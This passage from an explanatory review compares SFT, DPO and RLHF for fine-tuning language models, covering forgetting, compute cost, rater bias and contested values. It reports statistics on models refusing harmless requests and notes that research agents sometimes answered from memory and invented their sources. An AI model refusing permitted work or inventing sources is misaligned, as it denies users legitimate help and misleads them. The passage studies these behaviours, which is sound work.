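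When SFT and DPO used the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, average performance fell by 12.66% after SFT and by 2.71% after DPO. As with adapters, equal learning rates do not guarantee equal learning. In their main experiments, Thede and colleagues instead chose rates that gave similar results on the new subject, and average performance fell by a similar 2.43% after DPO. This makes it less likely that DPO caused less forgetting only because the model learned less.

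The difference is large, but its size depends partly on what counts as forgetting. After SFT on legal data, Gemma models' answers were 39.3% less verbose, which counts as forgetting even if lawyers would prefer shorter answers. Llama models became 13.5% worse at following instructions, which is plainly harmful. A later DPO stage reduced this loss to 1.7%, but Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often after it.

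DPO has an advantage here that it would not have in a pipeline starting from a base model. All seven models had already been through their makers' chat training, and the DPO loss helps preserve the resulting assistant behaviour by comparing each update with that earlier model, whereas SFT only imitates the new answers. The reference model would protect less in a pipeline starting from a base model, which has no assistant behaviour worth preserving.

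How much general ability a model loses during DPO also depends on the preference pairs. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one response. Training on the most evenly balanced pairs reduced general ability by 0.08 points, while training on a more lopsided group reduced it by 0.84 points for the same gain in matching human preferences. They suggest that reversing a model's strong preference takes large changes to its weights, and that reinforcing an existing one changes them for little benefit. They do not specify whether DPO updated all the weights.

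Adding DPO after SFT can make refusals better or worse. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) calls it "a trade-off operator, not a uniform upgrade". In Qwen 7B, DPO cut refusals of harmless requests from 18.6% to 13.7%, but also cut refusals of harmful ones from 92.4% to 89.5%. Two DPO runs on a Llama model used the same method of building pairs, but the "benign-first" run refused 29.5% of harmless requests and the "harmful-first" run refused 74.8%. It is unclear whether these runs trained all the weights.

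Developers can also make SFT less damaging without preference data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary SFT on alignment data severely reduced ability in maths and general knowledge, and that limiting how far each update could move the model's predictions lessened the loss. The paper does not specify whether training changed all the weights in these experiments. A well-chosen learning rate had a similar benefit in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Neither Thomson Reuters study reports figures comparing DPO with SFT that uses replay and a carefully tuned learning rate, the comparison that would matter most to a developer.

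### Methods that belong to both groups

Preference training can also be done in stages. In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on one kind of preference after another, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness. Their loss is meant to preserve what the model learned from earlier preferences and needs no separate reward model. They report better results than other methods on models of several sizes, though their abstract does not specify whether they trained all the weights. The Thomson pipeline also has two DPO stages, the first on general preferences and the second on research with tools.

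Preferences can also come from a model instead of a person. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, short for Self-Priority Alignment, start with a chat model and a set of risky prompts. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers and scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness.
2. It reads all the answers and scores, then writes an improved answer and scores that too.
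3. A filter keeps the prompt only if the improved answer beats every other on both scores, and discards prompts where the scores vary too much or not at all.
4. The method forms preference pairs by comparing harmlessness first and using helpfulness only to break ties.
5. The model trains on these pairs, with more weight on pairs whose scores differ widely.

Under the rule in step 4, an answer that scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness beats one that scores 8 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness. The rule is a strong human judgement about values, even though no human labels the answers. Huang and colleagues warn that a model's self-assessment can add bias and noise, especially if the model is weak. They chose models that were already somewhat aligned, so earlier human feedback probably influenced the scores. They report that the method improved both harmlessness and helpfulness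 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but do not specify in their main description whether all the weights changed.

Some preference pairs can be made without a human rater or a model's judgment. Chen and colleagues found that models asked to research a question sometimes answered from memory and invented their sources, typically about seven web links per report. A simple program made preference pairs by choosing a response that called a search tool over one that called none. SFT could show the model how to search, but the pair also trains it not to skip the search at that point. A label-free pipeline could easily include such pairs if "label-free" means only that no person ranks outputs.

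### What the comparisons cost

Sencar and colleagues needed almost no extra work to collect preference pairs, because the experts had already marked bad answers while searching for useful prompts. Most of the work went into finding those prompts and writing good answers, which SFT needs as well. By contrast, people often treat human preference labels as the expensive part of alignment.

DPO takes more computation per example than SFT. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass two, SFT on one answer takes three. DPO trains on two answers and also runs both through the reference model, so it takes 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 units, about 2.7 times as much if the answers are of equal length. The total can still be modest. Tice and colleagues completed each DPO run on their 6.9-billion-parameter models in five hours on six B200 chips, after they shortened the maximum text length to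 2,048 tokens. RLHF takes even more computation, because the model must generate new responses throughout training and the reward model must score them.

### Rater bias and disagreement about values

De Guzman wanted to avoid RLHF because raters pass their biases on to the model. Raters are also inconsistent. The three experts who judged the Islamic ethics models had helped write the framework, yet their agreement on individual prompts was only 0.142, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the comparison between the two expert-trained models, it was 0.036. Labels this noisy are a poor guide to small differences, although all three experts preferred both expert-trained models to the general one overall.

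A model trained without raters still learns the biases of whoever writes its examples. Suppose each rater's score is the right score plus a bias b that all raters share and a personal error with standard deviation s. The average over n independent raters still contains b, but the standard deviation of the personal error falls to s/√n. With a single author, averaging does not reduce this error. De Guzman worked alone, so his assumptions and ChatGPT's biases went into the model largely unchecked. A varied group of raters might well have produced a less biased model.

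De Guzman's point that outsiders can read a dataset is stronger against RLHF than against DPO, because DPO trains directly on preference pairs that outsiders could also read.

Neither approach settles whose values to teach when people disagree, which was one reader's objection to de Guzman's work. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a contested question and 40% prefer B, and the starting model gives both equally often. SFT on one answer from each person would lead the model to give A 60% of the time. SFT on a single author's answer would lead to A or B every time. Under RLHF, a perfectly fitted reward model would score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), and the best solution would have odds of

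(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of A are about 58 to 1, so the model would give A 98% of the time, compared with 60% when β = 1. This technical setting determines how often the minority's answer appears, and most users would never know that someone had chosen it.

Sencar and colleagues describe three ways to handle such disagreement. A developer can have the model present a range of reasonable views, let users choose the values it follows, or train it on one stated framework. They chose the third and say that their data does not represent what Muslims in general believe. Under their framework, the model should acknowledge legitimate disagreement among scholars, but they also removed a few examples on which reviewers could not agree about the best answer. Those may be the cases where the choice of values matters most, and the researchers could not have worked out how to handle them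 by collecting more demonstrations or preference labels.

| | SFT or document training | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Good answers or documents | A good and a bad answer to each prompt | Comparisons for the reward model, then more prompts |
| Main costs | Writing and revising the texts | The same, plus about 2.7 times the computation per example | A reward model and new responses throughout training |
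| Signal about bad answers | None in the loss, though filters can remove bad examples | Direct, but the good answer can become rarer too | Low scores, if the reward model recognises the problem |
| Forgetting | Often severe without careful tuning or replay; 12.66% in Thede and colleagues' matched runs | 2.71% in the same runs, from chat models | Probably less than SFT, since it uses on-policy data |
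| Evidence at scale | Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, alongside other training | Thomson, with an SFT term and later reinforcement learning | ChatGPT and many later assistants |
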